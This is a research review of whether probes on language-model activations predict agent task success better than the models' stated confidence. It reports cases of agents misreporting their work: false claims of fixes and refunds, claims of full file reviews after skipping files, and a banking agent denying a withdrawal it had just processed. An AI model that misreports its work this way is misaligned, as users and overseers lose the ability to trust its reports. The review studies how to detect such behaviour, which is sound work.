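# What language-model agents' internal activations show about task success, compared with what the agents say

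## Probes, stated confidence and how the two are scored

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. It reads a request, issues a command or edits a file, reads the result, and continues until it writes a closing message to the person who set the task. That message usually includes a claim about whether the task succeeded, and the claim is sometimes wrong. To estimate success from the model itself, researchers can ask it to state its confidence, or they can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict success from the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it runs. In many studies the probe predicts success better than the stated confidence, and researchers disagree about what the difference means.

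*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from logs of real software work in which a developer's program kept failing with errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before the rest of the program looks for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after the developer objected. The routine turned out to discard every piece of SQL (the database's command language) because each piece began with a comment. The agent had made the edit, but its claim that the edit fixed the problem was false.

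In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls this mismatch between an agent's claim of completion and the state of the environment "false success". In one example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it. Such claims accounted for nearly half of all failures in two of the study's three customer-service domains.

Both studies use only the trajectory, which is the full record of an agent's reasoning, its actions and what the environment returned. They therefore can't show whether anything in the network's computation already marked the fix as doubtful when the agent in the database case wrote that the tables would exist. If so, a probe could have recovered something that the report left out; otherwise the agent was simply wrong. The reporting gap is the difference between what a probe recovers about success and what the model states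 about it.

### From activations to a probe

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model keeps a running vector for each token. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta used in several of the early experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes an update from the token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and its values at a particular layer and token the activations, or hidden states. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

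Building a probe for the database agent would go like this. Run the agent on a large number of tasks. Pick a layer and a token, say the twentieth layer and the last token of the closing message, and save the vector h found there in every run. Check each outcome from outside, by restarting the server or running the tests, and label the run 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then fit

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

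Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the activations after each is multiplied by its weight, and b is a single number. The sigmoid function converts any number to one between 0 and 1. For example, an input of 0 gives 0.5, 1.39 gives 0.8, and −1.39 gives 0.2. Fitting adjusts w and b to make p high on the successes and low on the failures, without changing the language model. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, with successes towards one end and failures towards the other, which is why the early papers speak of a "truth direction".

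The last step is to test the probe on tasks not used to fit it. With thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples, w and b can separate almost any set of labels, even random ones, so a good score on the training runs means very little. Repeated runs of one task also have to be all in the training set or all in the test set. Otherwise the probe can learn to recognise the task and how it usually ends.

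Studies differ in which tokens they read and what they predict. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, read the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced any answer, so a probe can only predict how the model will do on the question. An early version of their software kept recording after generation began, which let output tokens leak into the saved vectors, and they had to fix it. For each question they sample ten answers and compute the semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. Their probe is unusual in that it predicts whether this entropy is high or low, and is never trained on whether an answer is correct. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, do predict correctness, and they combine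 the activations of many tokens. The simplest version averages them, another learns which tokens deserve more weight in the average, and a third uses the way pairs of activation features vary together. They argue for pooling on the grounds that a single vector carries information from earlier tokens only in compressed and filtered form.

Researchers use a probe to read information from the residual stream without changing it. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model generates, to see whether its behaviour changes.

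A probe that scores well on unseen tasks may still be detecting difficulty or length, because hard tasks fail more often and long ones may too. One control is a surface baseline, which predicts success from visible features alone, such as length, step count, wording or token confidence. Ghosh and colleagues found that a classifier given only the words of the question often matched their probe. Another control is a within-question comparison, which compares a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question so that difficulty cannot explain the difference.

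### Ways of asking the model

The most direct way to get a model's confidence is to have it append a percentage to its answer. This report calls the result stated confidence, though papers often call it verbalized confidence. The model generates it as ordinary text, like the rest of the answer, and the form of the request affects it. Ghosh and colleagues tried three forms on five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family. The first asked for a number from 0 to 100, and the second for one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". The third let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a correct answer, a loss of 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If all three measured the same quantity, they would rank the questions in much the same order, but the pairwise rank correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

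Stated confidence was also 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, yet in about a quarter of those cases the model then chose to pass. That choice is inconsistent with the stated confidence, because answering with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points on average, and passing is better only when the chance is below two thirds. These are small models, and larger ones may be more consistent. Still, when a study elicits stated confidence with only one prompt, its results reflect the prompt as well as the model.

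In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed the model a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to "True", called P(True), instead of asking it to state a number. P(True) falls between a statement and an internal measurement, because it comes from the model's output and needs no access to activations, but a user who reads the reply never sees it. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to lie close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples mostly improved calibration and helped much less with telling right answers from wrong ones.

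Token confidence is the probability that the model gave to the tokens it produced, usually averaged over the output. It requires no extra model runs, but it partly reflects how predictable the wording is. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, multiplied the token probabilities of whole sentences and found that "The Earth is flat" was roughly 18,000 times more probable than "The world is round and rotates". Averaging partly corrects for sentence length but not for how common the words are.

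### Ranking and calibration

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, succeeds at five, and writes "90%" after every one. Three measures are standard for scoring it.

Consider an agent that states a confidence of 0.9 on every task and succeeds on half of them. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Every pair is a tie for this agent, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the absolute difference between mean confidence and success rate across bins, weighting each bin by its size. All of this agent's predictions fall into one bin, so its ECE is the difference between 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.40. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence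 and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Each success contributes 0.01 and each failure 0.81, so the agent's average is 0.41.

A probe scores the same ten runs, giving 0.8 to four of the successes and one failure, and 0.2 to the other success and the other four failures. Of the 25 pairs of a success and a failure, it ranks 16 correctly, ties 8 and gets 1 wrong. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. Its ECE is 0 because four fifths of the runs scored 0.8 succeeded, as did one fifth of those scored 0.2. Its Brier score is 0.16.

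| Confidence given to the ten tasks | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| The probe's 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 90% on every success, 80% on every failure | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| 50% on every task | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

The agent in the third row ranks every success above every failure but is still badly calibrated, since it gives 80% confidence to tasks that always fail. Its Brier score is worse than that of a constant 50%. This is easy to correct, because anyone who learns that the agent's 80% means failure can use its reports. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly calibrated, but a single adjustment to the spread of their probabilities largely fixed this on three evaluations. As Sarfati and colleagues note, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores,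 so rescaling that preserves the order doesn't change it. Rescaling doesn't help the agent in the first row, because its confidence is constant and would remain so.

If a probe beats stated confidence on ECE alone, the reporting gap may be only a difference in scale, with the information already present in the model's statements. A gap in AUROC is harder to explain this way. The usual comparison also unfairly favours the probe, which has learned from labelled outcomes, including the typical success rate, while the model generally has to state its confidence without that feedback.

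The problem in the table's last row also occurs in practice. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all three signals, stated confidence had the lowest ECE after they recalibrated it, at 0.037, against 0.050 for the probe and 0.070 for agreement among sampled answers. The order was reversed by Brier score, at 0.171, 0.152 and 0.147 respectively. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the average success rate of 28%, so it did little to separate successes from failures. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. When Ghosh and colleagues used ten bins instead of fifteen, the probe's ECE fell from 0.050 to 0.034 with no change in its predictions, so comparing ECE values across papers is risky.

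### The first experiments, 2022–2023

Kadavath and colleagues, working at Anthropic on models of up to 52 billion parameters, also asked whether a model could predict its success before giving an answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, with an added output unit, to predict the share that would be correct. This is not strictly a probe, because the training changed the whole model. When the model was trained only on trivia, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on a word-prediction task. They also tried having the model write out its confidence as a percentage, but dropped the idea after seeing no major gains in early experiments. In a footnote, they raise an objection that has recurred in this research since, that the model might be learning how hard a question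 is in general and nothing about itself. As a partial check, they compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from a worry about training. A model that learns to imitate people, or to please human raters, may produce falsehoods even where the network represents the truth. They wanted to find what models know "distinct from what they say", and to do so without labels. For each yes-no question they ran the model on two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and saved both activation vectors. From each they subtracted the average vector of its group, so that the final word itself could not separate the two. They then fitted a linear probe to make this quantity small:

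(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

where p₊ and p₋ are the probe's probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. The first term pushes the two to add up to 1, as they must for a statement and its negation. The second rules out the empty solution of 0.5 for both. Averaged over five models, this contrast-consistent search answered 71.2% of questions correctly, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The method cannot tell which end of its direction means "true", and for scoring they took the better of the two readings, which flatters it slightly.

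Their most suggestive test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This cut the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed at about 83%. But most of the other models hardly reacted to the wrong answers, so the evidence for a difference between what a model knows and what it outputs came mainly from UnifiedQA.

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics, each labelled true or false. They trained a small neural network to predict the labels from a model's activations on five of the topics, then tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7B, another open model from Meta, and 83% for Llama-2-7B. Prompting OPT with a few labelled examples gave about 54%, hardly better than chance, and they did not run that comparison on Llama-2-7B. The classifier did less well on 245 sentences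 that OPT had written, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.76 depending on the layer.

By the end of 2023, the common view was that language models represent truth internally in a way that a simple classifier can detect. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* states this view in its title, though none of its experiments tests for lying. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reported experiments on the Llama 2 family in which linear representations of truth emerged as models grew, and larger models represented truth more abstractly, in a way that held across topics and kinds of sentence.

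*Truth is Universal* (2024) calls the idea of one general truth direction controversial, because a classifier trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated ones, although training on both kinds largely fixes this. Contrast-consistent search removes the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions and assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the problem that this second difference may be something else. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiments and got closely matching numbers. But they objected to the false sentences, many of which came from random substitution and were obviously absurd ("The zebra uses flying for locomotion"). When they built datasets from the models' own answers, the result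 was difficult to carry over.

An agent's closing message is text the model generates, and the original finding was weakest on such text. Later researchers therefore moved from whether networks represent truth to a narrower question. They asked whether the activations behind a particular answer or run help predict its success once its difficulty and wording are accounted for, and whether the model's own statement leaves that information out.

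## What agents say about their own success

To check an agent's closing message, a researcher needs a way to identify claims of success and a record of the outcome that is independent of what the agent wrote. Advani took 9,876 runs by eight models from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline, retail and telecom customers. Another language model plays the customer, and after each run a program compares the final state of the database with the state the task requires. Of these runs, 1,730 failed.

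Advani then searched the closing messages of the failed runs for two lists of phrases. The first included "successfully" and "all set", and the second included "I cannot" and "shall I proceed". Advani counted messages that matched only the first list as false successes and those that matched only the second as honest failures. About a fifth matched both or neither, and Advani called these ambiguous. Phrase matching is crude, but it agreed with human labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures. The sample excluded ambiguous messages, so it can't show how many false successes the lists missed.

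By this count, 616 failures, or 36%, were false successes. The share was 45% in airline and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, the one domain where the simulated customer can check the state independently. Advani suggests that such a check may discourage false claims, but treats this as a hypothesis because the evidence comes from one domain with 15 cases. The share also varied by model, from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Before a false claim, the Qwen model tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking the database.

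In AppWorld, the study's other benchmark, agents operate simulated email, payment and music apps. They write "success" or "fail" into a database field when they finish, so detecting their claims requires no phrase matching. Advani used published runs of four older models under four agent programs (the code that runs the model in a loop and handles its tool calls). Two of the programs wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail", so Advani excluded them. Under the other two, 1,879 failed runs had a status, and 1,425 of them (75.8%) were marked "success". This share ranged from 67% to 89% across models. Advani's overall range of 13% to 89% combines results from two benchmarks that have no models in common and detect claims differently.

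These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often an agent's claim is correct. The AppWorld counts show this for the two remaining programs. They wrote "success" in 2,014 runs, of which 589 (29%) had succeeded, and "fail" in only 454 runs, all of which had failed. The reported status, treated as a confidence score with only two values, has an AUROC of 0.62.

Advani also tested whether false successes can be detected from the text of a run. Five language models acted as judges on tau2-bench, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 in telling false successes from real ones, even with the full task specification in the prompt. A simple classifier trained on the words and word pairs of the closing messages reached about 0.83 on new tasks. Any probe on these runs would have to beat this text baseline, though part of the classifier's score may come from recognising the domain. Telecom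 supplies 44% of the real successes and 2% of the false ones, so knowing only whether a run came from telecom gives an AUROC of about 0.71. When Advani trained the classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC averaged about 0.67.

### Claims about work the agent never did

An agent can falsely claim success because it never saw the fact that contradicts its claim. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by checking agents' reports against their own tool calls. They gave agents five file-review tasks, including auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a set of mathematical proofs. All the files for a task fitted within the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The prompt asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

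The study ran twelve models 20 times per task, for a total of 1,140 runs because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks. A file counted as touched if one line unique to it appeared in the output of any tool call, including calls by subagents (helper agents that do part of the main agent's work). Even under this lenient rule, 67.9% of runs left at least one file untouched. A judge model then assessed the agent's report against the list of untouched files. The agent explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The share of incomplete runs in which the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

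Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew that the review was partial. In a further experiment on six models, telling agents to use subagents raised coverage, but depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that stayed incomplete still did not disclose the gap.

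The tasks were deliberately demanding, with many files and scattered evidence, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, and the behaviour is probably less common in short ones.

Developers now report on the same behaviour in their system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, describes a test from Anthropic's June 2026 card in which a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and missing features. It reports dishonest summaries in 65.2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.7% for Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5. These figures are second-hand. Smyth and colleagues also note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic.

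Fable 5 did far worse on the file reviews, where it touched every file in only 47 of 100 runs and misled the reader in 40 of the other 53. This is compatible with the coding result, because the failing tests in the coding session give the agent evidence of failure. An unread file produces no error message, so to report it the model has to compare the files it opened with the files it was supposed to open.

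Agents can also deny actions they have taken. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of banking agents, an automated check found explicit claims of an action that never happened in only 0.1% of 3,120 episodes. But agents broke a conduct rule in 287 episodes, and in 26.1% of those episodes, two judge models agreed that the agent had denied an action it had just carried out. Typically the agent processed a credit withdrawal after the deadline, then answered the customer's follow-up by saying the withdrawal period had expired, so someone reading only the messages would score this as a correct refusal.

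Some agents succeed and never report it. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated houses with only a camera view and required each episode to end with a report on the state of the task. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal state in 40.4% of episodes and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%. Doubao both reached the goal state and reported correctly in 37.1% of episodes, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%. InternVL often ran out of steps without reporting anything, so for this model a missing claim of success is weak evidence of failure.

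### Confidence at the end of a run

Confidence scores can rank runs more finely than claims of success, which are either present or absent. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected such scores from five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, as they searched the web to answer hard questions. With each tool call, the agent rated from 0 to 100 how likely the step was to retrieve useful information, not how likely its final answer was to be right. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts for confidence in the final answer on one of the models, and the scores followed the same pattern over time.

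At the last step, stated confidence separated correct runs from failed ones with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and even at 90% of the way all stayed below 0.70. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. An agent may be confident in a line of search that it later drops, so its confidence at that point has little to do with its final answer. The last stated confidence was on average 15 points above the mean of the first 70% of the run in successful runs and 6 points below it in failed ones.

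The agents were still badly overconfident, finishing with a mean confidence of 65% when only about 31% of runs succeeded (ECE 0.34). Recalibration can mostly fix this error of scale, as it can for the agent that gives 80% to every failure. Question difficulty is a more serious concern, because a model that only recognised hard questions would also get a high AUROC. To check this, Li and colleagues grouped one model's questions by how many of its eight attempts had succeeded. Five steps after the last change of direction, the AUROC was 0.74 for hard questions, 0.82 for medium ones and 0.77 for easy ones. The groups are broad, so this is a weaker test than comparing attempts at the same question, but difficulty doesn't seem to account for most of the signal.

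The results for coding agents are much less encouraging. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software projects. A separate agent built on the same model then read the task and the finished patch and estimated the chance of success. It could explore the code but not run it. The mean estimates were 73%, 77% and 61%, against true success rates of 35%, 22% and 27%. The AUROCs were 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, close to chance.

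The models' estimates before starting work were slightly better, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, although with 100 tasks the differences are within the noise. On one task, which concerned a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the model initially estimated a 45% chance of success, saying it might not know the setting's exact name. A reviewer using the same model then saw a plausible patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

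Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to look for bugs before estimating, which lowered their confidence. For GPT, confidence fell equally on successes and failures, and rescaling the original estimates gave better calibration (an expected calibration error of 0.01 against 0.30). For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failures, which would mean that looking for bugs helped them tell failures from successes, but neither difference was statistically significant.

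P(True) gives mixed results on agent runs. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) measured it for five models, showing each one the transcript of its own run up to the last action. The runs covered 200 tool-use tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and the three domains of tau2-bench.

| Study | Tasks | Source of the confidence | AUROC across models |
|---|---|---|---|
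| Li and colleagues | Web research | Number from the agent at its last step | 0.74–0.92 |
| Li and colleagues | Command-line tasks | Number from the agent at its last step | 0.79–0.87 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Code changes | Number from a reviewer on the same model | 0.51–0.58 |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | BFCL tool use | P(True) on the transcript | 0.75–0.85 |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | Telecom service | P(True) on the transcript | 0.61–0.85 |
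| Bouchard and Chauhan | Retail service | P(True) on the transcript | 0.59–0.71 |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | Airline service | P(True) on the transcript | 0.23–0.66 |

The value of 0.23 is very uncertain because the airline domain has only 50 tasks, and for most models the rarer outcome, success or failure, occurred in 13 or fewer of them. Confidence written out as a number was not consistently better than P(True), with AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.70 on the same tasks. Success rates don't explain the differences between models. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks, but their P(True) scores had AUROCs of 0.36 and 0.66. Token confidence was the weakest signal. In 91 of 240 combinations of model, domain and formula, it ranked failures above successes more often than not.

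The pattern probably depends on how much evidence of success the transcript contains. An agent that has found a web page matching every clue in the question has good evidence that its answer is right, while an agent that has run out of steps usually doesn't. A wrong patch can look like a right one until someone runs the hidden tests. The three studies also used different models and asked for confidence in different ways, and no experiment here varies one factor while holding the others fixed. Still, a probe could improve on stated confidence much more for coding agents than for search agents.

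### Mistakes, default exits and misreports

None of these measurements shows why an agent wrote something false. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh to see all the findings, but the user interface kept sending its own limit of 100, which bypassed the new default. In another, two tests of database indexes passed and the agent announced that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped the indexes in some situations. Such overstated success accounts for 235 (69.3%) of the claims in Yang and colleagues' catalogue. An agent whose tests have just passed has reason to expect success, so its claim may be a mistake. If so, its activations would contain no knowledge of failure for a probe to detect.

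The way an agent program ends a run can also produce a false claim of success. Two AppWorld programs never wrote "fail", although models from the same four families wrote it 454 times under the other programs. A status that is always "success" can't rank runs, so any probe with some signal will rank them better. The resulting reporting gap would be large, but it would mostly reflect the program's design.

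The file reviews come closest to showing a misreport, because the record of which files the agent opened was in its context when it wrote the report. Smyth and colleagues leave intent out of their definition of overclaiming and suggest that training may reward reports that look complete. They note that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, but they didn't test this explanation. Even if the explanation is right, the model may have learned to write that a review is complete without working out which files it skipped, or it may have identified them and left them out of the report. The report would read the same either way, and only the activations could distinguish the two.

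## Probes against stated confidence on single answers

It is easiest to test whether activations hold information that a model's stated confidence leaves out on single questions, because a researcher can grade each answer against a known solution and score a probe and the stated confidence on the same set. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the probe is sometimes better than the stated confidence at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, and sometimes only better calibrated.

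### Predicting success before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether a model's activations predict success before it writes anything. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each question, they saved the residual stream at the last token of the question, let the model answer, and graded the answer.

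Their probe has no fitted weights. They averaged the activations for the questions a model got right, averaged those for the questions it got wrong, and subtracted:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

A new question's score is the position of its activation along the direction w. This simple probe needs few examples. About 160 trivia questions were enough to find a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full 48,540.

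One baseline for the probe was the model's own estimate of how likely it was to answer the question correctly, requested in a separate prompt. Neither the probe nor the estimate had access to the answer, so the comparison is even in that respect. Another baseline was a classifier whose only input was the question, which a separate OpenAI model had converted into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

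The probe and the question classifier were trained only on general trivia from the TriviaQA dataset. On held-out trivia, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.83 across models, and that of stated confidence from 0.50 to 0.64. The same probe direction was then tested, unchanged, on questions about which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won an Olympic event. The probe had a higher AUROC than stated confidence for every model on all three sets. On cities, for example, its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.50 to 0.76 for stated confidence.

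Stated confidence was a weak baseline in some of these comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.499 and 0.502 on all four factual sets, no better than giving every answer the same percentage. This is the only Llama model in the study without "Instruct" in its name, the label for versions trained to follow requests, so the model may have been bad at giving a percentage when asked.

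On trivia, the stronger version of the question classifier, built from decision trees, had a higher AUROC than the probe for all six models (0.83 to 0.90). Much of the difference between easy and hard trivia is therefore visible in the question. When the subject changed to cities, the classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.61 and 0.71, and the probe's stayed well above that. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that the activations carry a signal about the model's own competence, though a probe could also transfer because it detects how famous a person or place is. For one Mistral model, the birth-year questions with the highest scores included those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein.

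The probe trained on trivia had mixed results on mathematics. On short sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", its AUROC was 0.78 to 0.86, but Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored higher than the probe, at 0.913 against 0.835. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps, the probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60, and no other method did better. A probe trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of the problems correctly, compared with 50% for the trivia probe, so the activations do hold some signal about success on these problems, along a different direction. The examples in the prompt showed only final numbers, and the models solved between 11% and 44% of the problems. Success on such a problem probably depends on steps that the model hasn't yet taken when it finishes reading the question.

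Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt pushed them towards a definite answer. Those questions had the lowest probe scores, below the questions the models tried and got wrong. In these cases the models' output reflected the signal the probe picked up, but as a refusal rather than a percentage. The study measured only ranking, so it can't show whether the probe would also have been better calibrated.

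### A gap in scale

Sarfati and colleagues measured both properties, and for their main model the probe had no advantage in ranking. That model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 that the company Eternis trained with reinforcement learning to forecast news events. A typical prompt contains a question, some background, five retrieved news articles, and instructions to give an answer and the probability that it is right. The instructions state that the score will depend on both under a version of the Brier rule.

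The model forecast each of the 302 test questions ten times, for 3,020 rollouts (complete attempts). The probe was a small classifier. Its input was a measure of how activation features at layer 21 of the model's 36 layers vary together across the tokens of the prompt and reasoning. It was trained on one graded forecast for each question in a separate training set.

The probe and the stated probability had nearly the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. The stated probabilities were close to accurate below 50% and too high above it. Forecasts given a probability of about 93% came true 70% of the time, and those given about 75% came true 44% of the time.

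The stated probabilities were too high, but forecasts at 0.93 still succeeded more often than those at 0.75. A user with past results could therefore relabel them as 0.70 and 0.44 without changing the ranking. The probe made this correction implicitly, because its training data included the outcomes, but it was no better than the stated probabilities at indicating which forecasts would fail. Sarfati and colleagues compared the probe with the raw stated probabilities, so their result doesn't show how much of its calibration advantage would remain after relabelling.

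Equal AUROCs don't prove that the two signals hold the same information, because they could make different mistakes. If so, a combination would beat both, but the forecasting experiments don't include one. Other results from the study suggest that both signals mainly reflect the question. A probe that read only the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. All ten forecasts of a question share one prompt, so this probe gives them the same score and can't tell good attempts from bad ones. Similarly, when Sarfati and colleagues forced a larger model from the same family to answer at once, its average stated confidence on each question stayed nearly the same as with full reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90).

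Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when the retrieved articles mentioned the correct answer, compared with 26% to 33% when they didn't. A probe could predict correctness well by detecting whether the articles settle the question, and the model could do the same when it states its confidence.

The calibration advantage also depended on the type of probe. Probes that learned which tokens to weight most heavily ranked forecasts well but remained overconfident. On questions from sources outside the training set, all the ECEs were less consistent, but the probe's was still lower than that of stated confidence, at 0.064 against 0.089 for sports questions from Sky Sports and 0.140 against 0.178 for Al Jazeera questions. The AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587 on the Al Jazeera set, so relabelling the stated confidence levels would help little there.

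Sarfati and colleagues also describe their probes as "lie detectors" for the model's written reasoning. They removed one news article at a time and measured how the forecast changed. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 0.05, and in 107 of these the reasoning text changed no more than it would by chance. The probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases. Because the stated probability did change when the article was removed, the failure in these cases was that the reasoning text didn't explain the article's influence, which is separate from misreporting the chance of success.

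### Gaps in ranking

The same study found a different result for GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, two open models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that Sarfati and colleagues did not train to forecast. On 2,960 test forecasts, the probes had AUROCs of 0.768 and 0.783, compared with 0.669 and 0.691 for stated confidence. The probes were also better calibrated, with ECEs of 0.054 and 0.102, compared with 0.287 and 0.255 for stated confidence.

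The size of the ranking gap is less certain, because the probes read the reasoning text up to the final answer, and that text sometimes contained a drafted answer or a probability. A probe that reads a written probability is partly reading the model's statement. Sarfati and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without forecasts whose reasoning contained either. For GLM-4.5-Air, 1,747 forecasts remained, and the probe's AUROC lead was 0.110 (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 remained, and the lead was 0.055, with a confidence interval that included zero.

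Training Eternis-Forecaster on forecasts may have taught it to put the ranking information into its stated probability, which the GLM models had not learned to do. But the models differ in many other respects, and an experiment on mathematics is evidence against this explanation. Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a method called DCPO, which rewards correct reasoning and accurate stated confidence separately. They trained a probe on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on 580 attempts at harder competition problems, reading the token just before the final answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.929. The best alternative was token confidence at 0.865, so stated confidence scored no higher than that even after training aimed at improving it. Stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.125 after an order-preserving rescaling, compared with 0.143 for the probe. For the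 same model without this training, the probe's AUROC was 0.894 and token confidence's was 0.752, but that experiment did not collect stated confidence.

In most of these comparisons, a probe could do better simply by recognising hard questions. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) rules this out by comparing answers to the same question. It defines a model's knowledge of a fact, under a given scoring method, as the share of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. It describes a model as having hidden knowledge if a probe on the model's activations gives a higher share than any score computed from its output probabilities.

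One study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions each, asking who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers, graded them with another language model, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. It trained a linear probe on 2,000 examples from other questions.

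One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, and its token probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three pairs. P(True) did so in five, but gave "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group" the same 0.980. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, but its probabilities were far too low, with a score of just 0.080 for the correct answer "Volvo".

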